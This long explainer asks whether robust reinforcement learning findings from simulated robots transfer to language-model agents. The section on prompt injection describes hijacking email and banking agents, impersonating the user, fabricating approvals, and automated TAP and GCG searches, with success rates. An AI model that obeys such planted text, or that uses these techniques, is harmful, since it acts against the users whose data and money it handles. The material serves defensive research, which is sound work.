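# Do robust reinforcement learning results carry over to large-scale and language-model agents?

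## What have robust reinforcement learning experiments on small benchmarks found?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train agents that keep working despite disturbances, such as false sensor readings, a weakened motor, or an attacker tampering with the agent's observations.

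Most findings in robust reinforcement learning come from small neural networks that control simulated robots or play Atari video games. The agents that companies deploy today are often language models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which read text and images and call software tools. Results from a simulated one-legged robot may not hold for these agents. Checking whether they do requires knowing what the small experiments found and which conclusions their evidence supports.

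### Agents, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state; in the work described here a neural network computes it. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

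return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a partially observable model, in which the policy receives only an observation of the state and may also use its memory of earlier observations.

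Hopper, for example, is a standard test task in which the agent controls a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent receives 11 numbers describing the robot's posture and speed, and sets the force at each joint. The reward grows as the robot hops forward without falling.

A language-model agent fits the same description. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a policy in a partially observable decision process, where its actions are either ordinary text or structured commands that call a tool or change something in the environment. The paper contrasts this with the older use of reinforcement learning on chatbots, where an episode is a single step with one prompt, one response and one score. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes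 the loop for an agent that answers questions. The model reads its context, which is all the text available to it, and writes either a tool call or a final answer. If it calls a tool, the result is added to the end of the context and the model chooses again. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right. The objective can also be simpler than a robot's. For example, *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) drops the discounted sum and trains on the final reward alone.

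The same definitions cover a hopping robot and a coding assistant, so theorems about decision processes apply to both. But the main results of robust reinforcement learning are experimental, and a result for a robot that observes 11 numbers does not guarantee the same result for an agent that reads a page of text.

### Where a disturbance can enter

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty control tasks and sorted disturbances by the point at which they enter the loop:

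- Observation: the agent acts on a false picture of the state, because of sensor noise, a delay or tampering.
- Action: the agent chooses one action and the environment carries out a slightly different one.
- Dynamics: the environment behaves differently from the one the agent trained in. Gravity is stronger, say, or the robot's torso is longer.
- Reward: the agent receives a false score.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the policy itself as a further target.

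Schott and colleagues point out that false rewards matter only during training, because an agent that has stopped learning does not use its reward. They also note that a false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's actions, while a change in the dynamics can alter the outcome even if the agent's actions stay the same.

A disturbance may be random, or an adversary may choose it to do as much damage as possible. A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, what information it has and what its goal is. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, caps the size of the change. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks found against it, so that it learns to resist them. One optimiser searches the allowed disturbances for the one that hurts the current policy most, and another adjusts the policy to do as well as possible under that disturbance. Schott and colleagues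 warn that if the allowed set is extremely large, training ends with a policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random.

### False observations of a true state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal treatment of false observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary ν cannot change the environment's true state s, but it can show the agent a different state, ν(s), from a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the environment moves on from s. Similarly, a GPS error does not move a car, but a route planned from the wrong location may run into a wall.

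Training seeks the policy with the best return under the worst adversary:

max over π of [ min over ν of the expected return ], with ν(s) in B(s) for every state s

This is harder than the ordinary problem, as a toy example in the paper shows. The example has three states and two actions, and gives a reward of 1 for the right action in each state. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without an adversary earns 100. If an adversary can show that policy any state in place of the true one, it can make the policy choose wrongly every time and earn 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state earns 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores what it observes. Zhang and colleagues use the example to prove that the best deterministic policy can be worse than a random one, and that sometimes no single policy is best from every starting state.

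### The smoothness regulariser

The coin-flipper is robust because its behaviour does not depend on what it sees. A useful agent cannot go that far, but its actions could at least change little when the observation changes a little. Zhang and colleagues prove that the return lost to the worst adversary is at most

α × (the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted false state can cause)

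They measure the change by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest one-step reward. The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, the value in their robot experiments, α is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when this distance is about 0.01 or less. It is better read as a reason to try the method than as a guarantee about the trained agents.

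The method adds a penalty, the smoothness regulariser, to an existing training algorithm. For the walking robots that algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which developers also use to train language models. In each round the agent acts on true observations. For every state it visited, the program then searches B(s) for the false state that would change the action distribution most. It multiplies the size of that change by a weight κ and adds the result to the quantity that training minimises. The robot policies draw actions from a bell curve around a mean action, so the penalty is a scaled squared distance between the mean actions at the true state and the worst false one.

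Zhang and colleagues ran the inner search either with ten steps of noisy gradient search, which can miss the worst case, or with a convex relaxation, a simplified version of the network's equations that gives a guaranteed upper limit on the change. In both cases, ε started at zero and grew over the first three quarters of training.

The table gives their results for three walking robots using the gradient-search version of the regulariser. "Under attack" means the lowest average return among five attacks. A budget of 0.075 lets the adversary shift every number in the observation by up to 0.075 after the numbers are rescaled to a common range.

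| Task | Budget ε | Ordinary PPO, no disturbance | Ordinary PPO, under attack | PPO with attacks on half its training steps, under attack | PPO with smoothness regulariser, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 42 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | −12 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 98 | 6,074 |

Agents trained directly under attack performed very poorly. On Humanoid they scored only 234 even without any disturbance, so they had barely learned the task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation: disturbances compound over an episode, so a strong attack can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while it learns little from a weak one. The regulariser avoids this problem because the agent acts on true observations throughout training.

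The comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training in general. The attack used in those training runs searched for false states that seem bad on their own, but false states do damage by leading the agent to take bad actions. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that this attack does not work well against PPO.

### An adversary that learns

All five attacks use a shortcut to choose each false observation. One, for example, maximises the change in the agent's action, while others use an estimate of how good each action is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues followed up in 2021 with *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which replaced the shortcuts with a second reinforcement learning agent that learns to choose the false observations.

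The attack holds the victim's policy fixed, so the victim becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary sees the true state, picks a perturbation as its action, and receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. In practice, the adversary's network proposes a shift Δ, the program clips s + Δ back into the allowed set B(s), the victim acts, and the adversary learns from the result. Training requires running the victim many times, but not access to its weights or gradients.

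The difference is clearest on Ant, a four-legged robot whose observation has 111 numbers. At a budget of 0.15, the strongest attack from the 2020 paper cut an ordinary policy's return from 5,687 to 268, and the robot nearly stopped moving. The learned adversary lowered the return to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

Some of this weakness does not come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on a small grid with its policy stored in a table. Shifting its apparent position by one square was enough to keep sending it into traps. This matters for scale because a larger network might correct errors in perception but would not by itself fix a plan that leaves no room for them.

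The defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), builds on the attack. The agent and adversary take turns training, each for a round while the other is frozen. While the adversary is frozen, the agent faces a partially observable problem, because it doesn't see the true state but can use earlier observations to help infer it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried policies with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, as well as feedforward networks, which have no memory. They also combined the LSTM version with a smoothness penalty like the one in their earlier paper.

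The returns below are again the lowest average under any attack, this time out of six attacks, including the learned adversary. Each figure comes from the agent with median robustness among 21 training runs.

| Training method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Ant, ε = 0.15 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | −872 | −660 |
| Smoothness regulariser | 1,076 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 976 | 33 | 2,170 |
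| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM, with smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Combining ATLA with the smoothness regulariser does best on every task. The ranking of the other methods is less clear than the paper's text suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that feedforward ATLA outperforms the regulariser on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own figures show it doing worse on both (976 against 1,076 on Hopper, and 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d). With an LSTM, ATLA does better than the regulariser on those two tasks and worse on Ant and HalfCheetah. Some of the gaps are also small relative to the noise. For example, the regulariser's score of 1,076 on Hopper has a standard deviation of 791 across 50 episodes.

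### How small the experiments were

Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, Walker2d's and HalfCheetah's have 17 each, Ant's has 111 and Humanoid's has 376. The feedforward policies in both papers have two hidden layers of 64 units each, which gives about 5,000 parameters for Hopper and under 30,000 for Humanoid. An 8-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, has about 270,000 times as many parameters as the Humanoid policy.

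Ordinary training ran for 2 million steps on Hopper, compared with 5 million for ATLA, and for 10 million steps on Ant and Humanoid. The 2020 paper also covers four Atari games, where the policy is a convolutional network that takes screen images as input. Training on these games ran for 6 million frames on a single graphics card.

The experiments were unusually thorough because they were small. For each method and task, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, picked the median one, and then trained 100 to 200 separate adversaries against it, keeping the worst result. Few groups could do that with a large language model, so evidence from larger systems will probably be less thorough, even where it supports the same conclusions.

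### Five findings to test on larger systems

Together with other small-scale work, the two papers support five findings.

1. Undefended policies fail under small, optimised disturbances. "Optimised" is the important word. Random noise within the same budget did the ordinary Humanoid policy no harm (5,648, against 5,271 undisturbed), while the best attack left it with 884. In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range took Zhang and colleagues' undefended agent from a perfect score of 21 to the worst possible, −21. Sandy Huang and colleagues had reported the weakness earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), on four Atari games and three training algorithms. They also found that attacks built against one policy carried over to other policies for the same game.

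2. Adversarial training recovers much of the loss, within the budget it trained for. This holds only if the term includes the smoothness penalty and ATLA, since the crude version often made matters worse. On that reading, the best agents in the 2021 paper won back 45 per cent of the return that ordinary PPO lost on Hopper, 64 per cent on Walker2d, and about 70 per cent on Ant and HalfCheetah.

3. Learned adversaries expose failures that simpler attacks miss. Ant is one case. Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), found another in a setting where the attacker cannot touch the observations at all. It is a second player in the same simulated world and affects the victim only by how it moves. The victims had trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, and learned opponents reliably beat them after less than 3 per cent as many training steps. The opponents were not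 strong players. They won by moving in ways that threw the victim's network into unfamiliar territory. Defences have the same trouble: according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier methods based on smoothness were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

4. Protection is tied to the disturbance in training. Gu and colleagues observe that designers usually build robust policies for one type of disturbance. In two of their robot-arm tasks, which varied features of the scene such as the position of a door or the colour of an object, ATLA was less stable than a rival method. Ezgi Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), reports something worse than a lack of transfer. Atari policies trained to resist tiny pixel changes were less robust than ordinary policies to natural changes in the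 image, such as brightness, blur and rotation.

5. Robustness can lower clean performance, meaning the return with no disturbance. The smoothness regulariser roughly halved it on HalfCheetah, though it raised it on Humanoid.

Such findings could carry over in three ways. The direction of an effect may hold, so that optimised attacks still do more harm than noise and suitable training still helps. The ranking of methods may hold, in which case the defence that did best on the robots is the one to try first on a language model. Or the numbers may hold, so that a given attack budget reduces performance by about the same proportion.

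The small experiments give much stronger reason to expect some findings to carry over than others. The main effects went in the same direction on every walking robot in both papers. The ranking changed between Hopper and Ant, two robots in the same simulator, so it would be surprising if it stayed the same for text. The numbers depend on a unit that text does not have. There is no obvious way to change a sentence by 0.075, and an attacker who uses prompt injection (planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read) does not need to keep the change small.

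## How do attacks on a language-model agent differ from attacks on a control policy?

A language-model agent gets its instructions as text, and much of what it observes is text too. Prompt injection exploits this overlap. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so.

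An indirect injection is hostile text that a third party gets to the agent through a tool. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text, for instance to make a translation service do some other job. The indirect kind is closer to a false sensor reading, since the attacker reaches the agent only through its observations.

### The instruction hierarchy

A language model reads its whole context as a single stream of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) describes how the surrounding software inserts special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends, and labels each message with a role such as user or tool. An email cannot contain a genuine marker, because the software turns any imitation into ordinary text tokens. But the model processes all the messages together and has to learn from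 training what the markers mean.

Wallace and colleagues argued that models gave text from strangers the same priority as text from developers. They proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's system messages outrank the user's messages, which outrank tool outputs. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the message formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto the same order, with system and developer messages together at the top. Tool results stay at the bottom even when the format puts them inside a user message.

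The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the developer's. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could prevent injections by never following lower-ranking instructions, but it would then follow instructions much less well. For their first version, they assumed that any instruction in a web page or other tool result is unauthorised. They trained the model to ignore such instructions when browsing, and left other tools out of this training to test whether the model would also ignore instructions in those tools' results.

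### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment that much of the later work uses. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with stored data and tools that read or change it. A user task is a request from the user, such as asking how many appointments they have on a certain day. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The attack inserts text into placeholders in some fields, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the data to see whether the agent completed either task, because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection.

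The first version of AgentDojo paired 97 user tasks with injection tasks to make 629 test cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all of the added cases are in the office suite. AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved under attack, and the targeted attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

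The 2024 scores are out of date. Models then solved fewer than 66 per cent of the user tasks, and one fixed attack message worked on GPT-4o in 48 per cent of cases. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack works on the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro in less than 10 per cent of cases with no added defence. Testers have therefore moved to attackers that adapt. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, lets Claude Opus 4.6 refine each attack up to six times.

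A low attack success rate does not always mean that an agent resists attacks. In one set of trials in *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. But according to the logs, the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague, so some attacks may have failed only because it did not act.

### The two threat models side by side

The table compares the usual attack on a robot's observations with a typical indirect injection.

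| | False sensor readings | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Every number, slightly | One passage of text, completely |
| Budget | Largest shift per number, ε | Which passages the attacker can write, their length, and the number of tries |
| True situation | Stays the same, but the sensors misreport it | Contains the planted text, but the user's request stays the same |
| Attacker's knowledge | The true state at each step, and often the network's weights | Often neither the weights nor the user's request |
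| Goal | The lowest possible return | Usually one specific action, such as a payment |
| Timing | Every step | Usually once, before the run starts |

The injection attacks in the third row could also count as changes to the environment. AgentDojo stores its injection placeholders in the environment's data, so an agent that opens a poisoned email observes its contents accurately. Any falsehood is in what the email claims or implies about the user's wishes. Treating injection as a change to the observation is still more useful here, because what the user wants stays the same.

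A robot's attacker usually knows much more than a language-model agent's attacker. The robot's attacker sees the true state and picks a new false one at every step, while someone who poisons a web page writes the text before the user has asked for anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that 28 of 37 attack papers assumed no access to the model's internals.

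Not knowing the user's request may barely reduce an attacker's chance of success. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared injections tailored to one known request with injections meant to work across many. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the tailored ones succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts and the general ones in 45.2 per cent. However, when Debenedetti and colleagues' attack message addressed the user or the model by the wrong name, its success rate fell by about half.

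The difference in goals affects how the reward must be defined. In 30 of the 37 papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, the attacks were meant to corrupt the agent's actions or output, mostly by hijacking them. An agent can finish the user's task and send the attacker a file in the same run, so a return that counts only the user's task might not fall. The robot objective assumes an adversary that minimises return, so it would miss this attack unless the designer also added a penalty for the harm to the reward.

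Some of these contrasts reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Zhang and colleagues, whose state-adversarial process is the standard model of false observations, cite earlier work on an attack much closer to prompt injection, in which the attacker acts at only some steps and lures the agent to a chosen state.

### Writing an injection as a false observation

Hofer and colleagues write the agent's context as a fixed part, with the attacker's tokens inserted at a certain place. This fits the notation of the state-adversarial process. Let f be everything the attacker cannot touch, including the system prompt and the user's request. Let d be the text that would normally fill the open slot, and let C(f, d) be the two combined. Then

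s = C(f, d)

ν(s) = C(f, z)

B(s) = all contexts C(f, z) in which z is a string of at most L tokens

The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), as before. The definitions still apply because B(s) can be any set of states, but results that depend on B(s) being small may not carry over.

Zhang and colleagues describe B(s) as usually a set of "neighboring" states, close enough to the true state that the observation stays meaningful. They warn that the problem can become trivial if the adversary may substitute anything. An injection can substitute anything within its slot, but the problem is still worth solving because the injection leaves f, which contains the user's request, unchanged. In the standard attack on a robot, no part of the observation is protected in this way, because the adversary may shift every number.

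Their smoothness bound also becomes uninformative. It grows with the largest change in action probabilities across B(s). B(s) contains both "the meeting is at 10" and "the meeting is at 11", and an email assistant should make different calendar entries for the two. The largest change is therefore close to 1 for any useful assistant, and at 1 the bound is at least as large as the most any policy could lose. Forcing the change towards zero would produce an assistant that ignores its email, much like the coin-flipping policy.

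A better measure of distance between strings would not be enough if it compared only the words. Changing one digit of an account number redirects a payment, while rewording an entire email may change nothing that matters. The right response also depends on who wrote the text. "Send the report to Dana" is an order if the user typed it, but only information if it appears on a web page. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds that the same tool output can be plain data in one context and imply an instruction in another. A good policy must respond very differently when the author changes, and it must largely ignore a stranger's commands while still using the facts the stranger supplies.

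### Why counting strings does not settle the matter

The Walker2d robot observes 17 numbers. With a budget of ε = 0.05, the permitted observations form a 17-dimensional box with sides of 0.1 and a volume of 10⁻¹⁷ in the rescaled units. An attacker who controls 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can choose among

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ strings.

Even the small box contains infinitely many points, so we cannot conclude from the number of possible inputs that text is vastly harder to defend. An Atari agent typically sees an 84-by-84 greyscale image, and changing each pixel by at most one brightness level allows about 3⁷⁰⁵⁶, or 10³³⁶⁶, versions of it. That is far more than the 10⁵⁰⁰ for text, and a person would not notice the changes.

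The difficulty of an attack depends on how many of the inputs available to the attacker would work and how quickly the attacker can find one. When those inputs are numbers within fixed bounds, the attacker can use gradients to guide the search, and the defender can sometimes compute a guarantee that covers every input within the bounds. Neither technique carries over easily to text.

Hofer and colleagues' experiments on AgentDojo show what replaces it. They tested two ways of searching for injections:

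- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the victim's gradients to choose 30 tokens around a fixed command. The result is mostly gibberish.
- TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) uses a second language model to write readable injections and revise them in light of the victim's responses. It needs no access to the victim's weights.

GCG succeeded in 24.1 per cent of attempts on Qwen3-4B and TAP in 45.2 per cent. Choosing GCG's replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using the gradients. GCG tried 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or about 205,000 strings per run, while TAP's generic claims of authority often worked the first time. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower success rate to its instability at the amount of compute they used, so more compute might narrow the gap.

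The same TAP search succeeded in less than 5 per cent of attempts on GPT-5, although with four tries it succeeded at least once in up to 30 per cent of test cases. Only the target model differed, since the attacker had the same enormous choice of strings against both.

### What the two cases share

Language-model agents and control policies both act in sequence, so one mistake can lead to others. AgentDojo's user tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and an injection that the agent reads early normally stays in its context for the rest of the run. One injection can therefore influence many later decisions, whereas someone attacking a robot's control policy sends a new false reading for each decision.

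Compounding errors can also make an attack fail. One AgentDojo injection asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details. GPT-4o never completed it in the 2024 tests, often because it did only one of the two tasks. But many harmful goals need only one tool call, and a call such as a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, whereas a robot can often recover from one bad step.

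Reinforcement learning can train the attacker in both settings. Wallace and colleagues trained a language model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it when it confused the victim. The learned adversary in the robot experiments was trained in the same way, but it shifted sensor readings instead of writing text. The reward is harder to design for attacks on a language-model agent, because an attacker rewarded only for a completed theft learns little from a victim that almost always refuses. TAP does not train its attacker but faces the same problem, so Hofer and colleagues had a judge model score partial progress from 1 to 10. The judge was unreliable, and on Qwen3-4B only 52 per cent of the successes it predicted were real.

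### Is injection a failure to track authority?

The formal mapping suggests that a hijacked agent misidentifies who is entitled to give it orders, which is a different fault from overreacting to small changes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of language models processing identical web passages wrapped in different role markers. Only the markers varied, so the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then gave the models user-style text marked as tool output. In all four models, the classifier's average probability that this was user text was still between 76 and 88 per cent.

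They call this role confusion. The model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds, and the official label has little effect. To test whether this confusion affects how often attacks succeed, they put the same command to upload a secret file into 212 framings and ran 1,000 attacks on an agent. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most. This correlation does not prove that role confusion made the attacks succeed, since a framing that sounds like the user may also be more persuasive in other ways. The classifier tests covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

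Edelman and colleagues found similar behaviour in frontier models. On AgentDojo's office tasks, six models followed text that impersonated the user at 63 to 104 per cent of the rate at which they followed the same requests from the real user. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.7 per cent of the impersonated requests and 28.6 per cent of the real ones. The test favoured the attacker because no tool filtered the injected text. The results also complicate Ye and colleagues' account, since the models relied on imitation formatting as well as style. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one of these cues gave it little or no protection against the other.

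These failures are odd because the correct answer is in the context. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer network could look up the true role from the genuine markers. A robot with a false sensor reading can't rely on such a lookup, because its current observation may not reveal the true state.

Some evidence fits the authority view less well. GCG's gibberish contains no readable claim to authority, yet it raises the success rate well above that of the bare command. This looks more like the brittleness of the robot policies, unless the gibberish also makes the command register as user text, which Hofer and colleagues did not measure. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that when instructions carried explicit priority numbers, models reacted to the exact values even if the ranking stayed the same. Knowing the source may not be enough to stop an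 attack either, since *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes models that identified an injection without neutralising it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, raise a deeper objection: the role label often does not settle who has authority. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent can know perfectly well that this is an email and still not know whether the approval is real. If the genuine and the fraudulent case look identical, the agent must pay with the same probability p in both, so

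(chance of paying the fraud) + (chance of refusing the genuine claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. The theorem applies only where such a pair of cases exists, and an independent check with the department head would let the agent tell the two cases apart. Without that check, the agent faces the original state-adversarial problem, in which two different true states can produce the same observation.

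Their experiment shows that attackers can exploit this. An attacker model revised its emails to an email assistant until the assistant sent a reply, although the user had asked only for tasks such as summaries. It succeeded against claude-sonnet-4-6 in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. The best of these emails also worked on three other models, in 63 to 93 per cent of cases.

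Authority therefore explains more of the evidence than smoothness does, if authority covers both who wrote a text and whether its claims of permission are true. Better training might solve the problem of identifying who wrote a text, but verifying a claim of permission sometimes requires a check outside the conversation.

The smoothness regulariser's idea of training for the same behaviour with and without an attack can still be useful. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to answer as if it had never seen the unauthorised instruction. In their method, authority rather than distance determines which changes should have no effect. With no ε to define those changes, the training depends on examples of attacks, and its protection depends on how well the model generalises from them.

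## Do image inputs and large networks make a policy harder to protect?

Unlike text, images have a unit of change. An attacker can shift every pixel by at most ε, just as it can shift a robot's joint readings, so the definitions from the robot experiments apply directly to camera images. But a colour photograph can have hundreds of thousands of numbers, far more than a set of joint readings, and the networks that read photographs are far larger than the robot policies.

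More inputs make an ordinarily trained network easier to attack, but adversarial training can remove much of that effect. Larger networks have also become more robust to small pixel changes when trained on more data, although progress is slow. Scale hurts mathematical guarantees of robustness the most.

### Why more inputs help the attacker

Training minimises a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient entry gᵢ gives the rate at which the loss rises as input i increases. If an attacker may move each of d inputs by up to ε, its best small move is to push every input in whichever direction raises the loss:

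rise in loss ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows how this sum depends on d. Before training starts, standard practice gives each neuron random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer, and it also makes a typical gradient entry shrink like 1/√d. There are d entries, so their sum grows like d × 1/√d = √d.

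Compare Walker2d's 17 numbers with a common input for Atari agents, four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers:

√28,224 / √17 ≈ 168 / 4.1 ≈ 41

For the same ε, the attacker can raise the loss about 41 times as much. The extra inputs don't make random noise comparably more harmful, because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out across inputs. The gap between optimised attacks and noise therefore also grows like √d.

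The factor of 41 overstates the difference between the experiments, which used different budgets. Zhang and colleagues let their attacker move Walker2d's rescaled readings by 0.05 but Atari pixels by only 1/255, or about 0.004. Multiplying each budget by the square root of the input size gives 0.21 for Walker2d and 0.66 for Atari, a ratio of about 3. The comparison is still rough because rescaled joint speeds and pixel brightness are measured in different units.

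### When training removes the effect

The proof covers networks at initialisation, with independent random weights and a common type of neuron, the ReLU. It does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that most large networks now use. It also approximates the loss as linear near the input, which is reasonable only for small ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the images to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, vulnerability still grew with image size, even though the larger images contained no new information and accuracy without an attack stayed the same.

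Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, eliminated it at about the point where accuracy began to fall. But for a given loss of accuracy, the networks reached the same robustness at every image size. On real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness with the full images than with shrunken copies.

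The number of inputs is therefore only part of the problem. Ordinary training also leaves a network sensitive to changes that never occur in real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure this excess sensitivity. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as, for example, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions. Real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20.

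Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, though even the best network's classes had far higher dimension than real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires closing this gap. The correlation supports their conclusion, but the direction of cause is less clear. A tiny change to a noise image can make a fragile network confidently classify it as a cat. The images it labels "cat" are therefore still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction, so their high dimension may partly be another measure of the same fragility.

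### Why guarantees weaken with scale

Testing a policy against attacks can show only that those attacks failed, whereas a certificate proves that no attack within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. Some certificates use convex relaxation, a simplified version of the network's equations that Zhang and colleagues also used in one form of their regulariser.

The simplest relaxation tracks a range of possible values for each neuron and ignores how those values depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a neuron computes x − x. The result is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x as unrelated gives a range from −2 to 2. Better relaxations keep track of some of these dependencies but need more computation. Any error in the ranges passes to the next layer. In a wide network many such errors are added together at each layer, and in a deep network this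 happens over many layers.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, give a certificate for policies in the state-adversarial setting:

lost return ≤ α × c × ε × (product of the layers' norms)

Here α is the constant from Zhang and colleagues' smoothness bound, c is 1/4 for a policy that chooses among separate actions, and a layer's norm is an upper limit on how much it can stretch a change in its input. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. By a rough calculation, their norm for a square layer with standard random weights is about 11 at a width of 64 and about 75 at a width of 4,096, but such a layer stretches a change in its input by at most about 2.8 times at either width.

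For three layers of width 64, the product of the norms is about 1,300. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the certified bound on the loss is roughly 330,000 times the largest reward, even though the loss can't exceed 200 times that reward. With three layers of width 4,096, the bound is more than 300 times looser. Training can shrink the norms, but they would have to shrink enormously for the bound to be useful.

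The paper's main theorem is that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, can never raise this bound. This is weaker than the claim in the title, because if two weights cancel each other's effect, deleting one makes the policy more sensitive even though the bound goes down. In experiments on three walking robots, moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25 per cent and kept at least 95 per cent of clean performance.

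Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an observation and takes the most common action. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, lead to that action. No attack can then change the action while the total length of its shift is less than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

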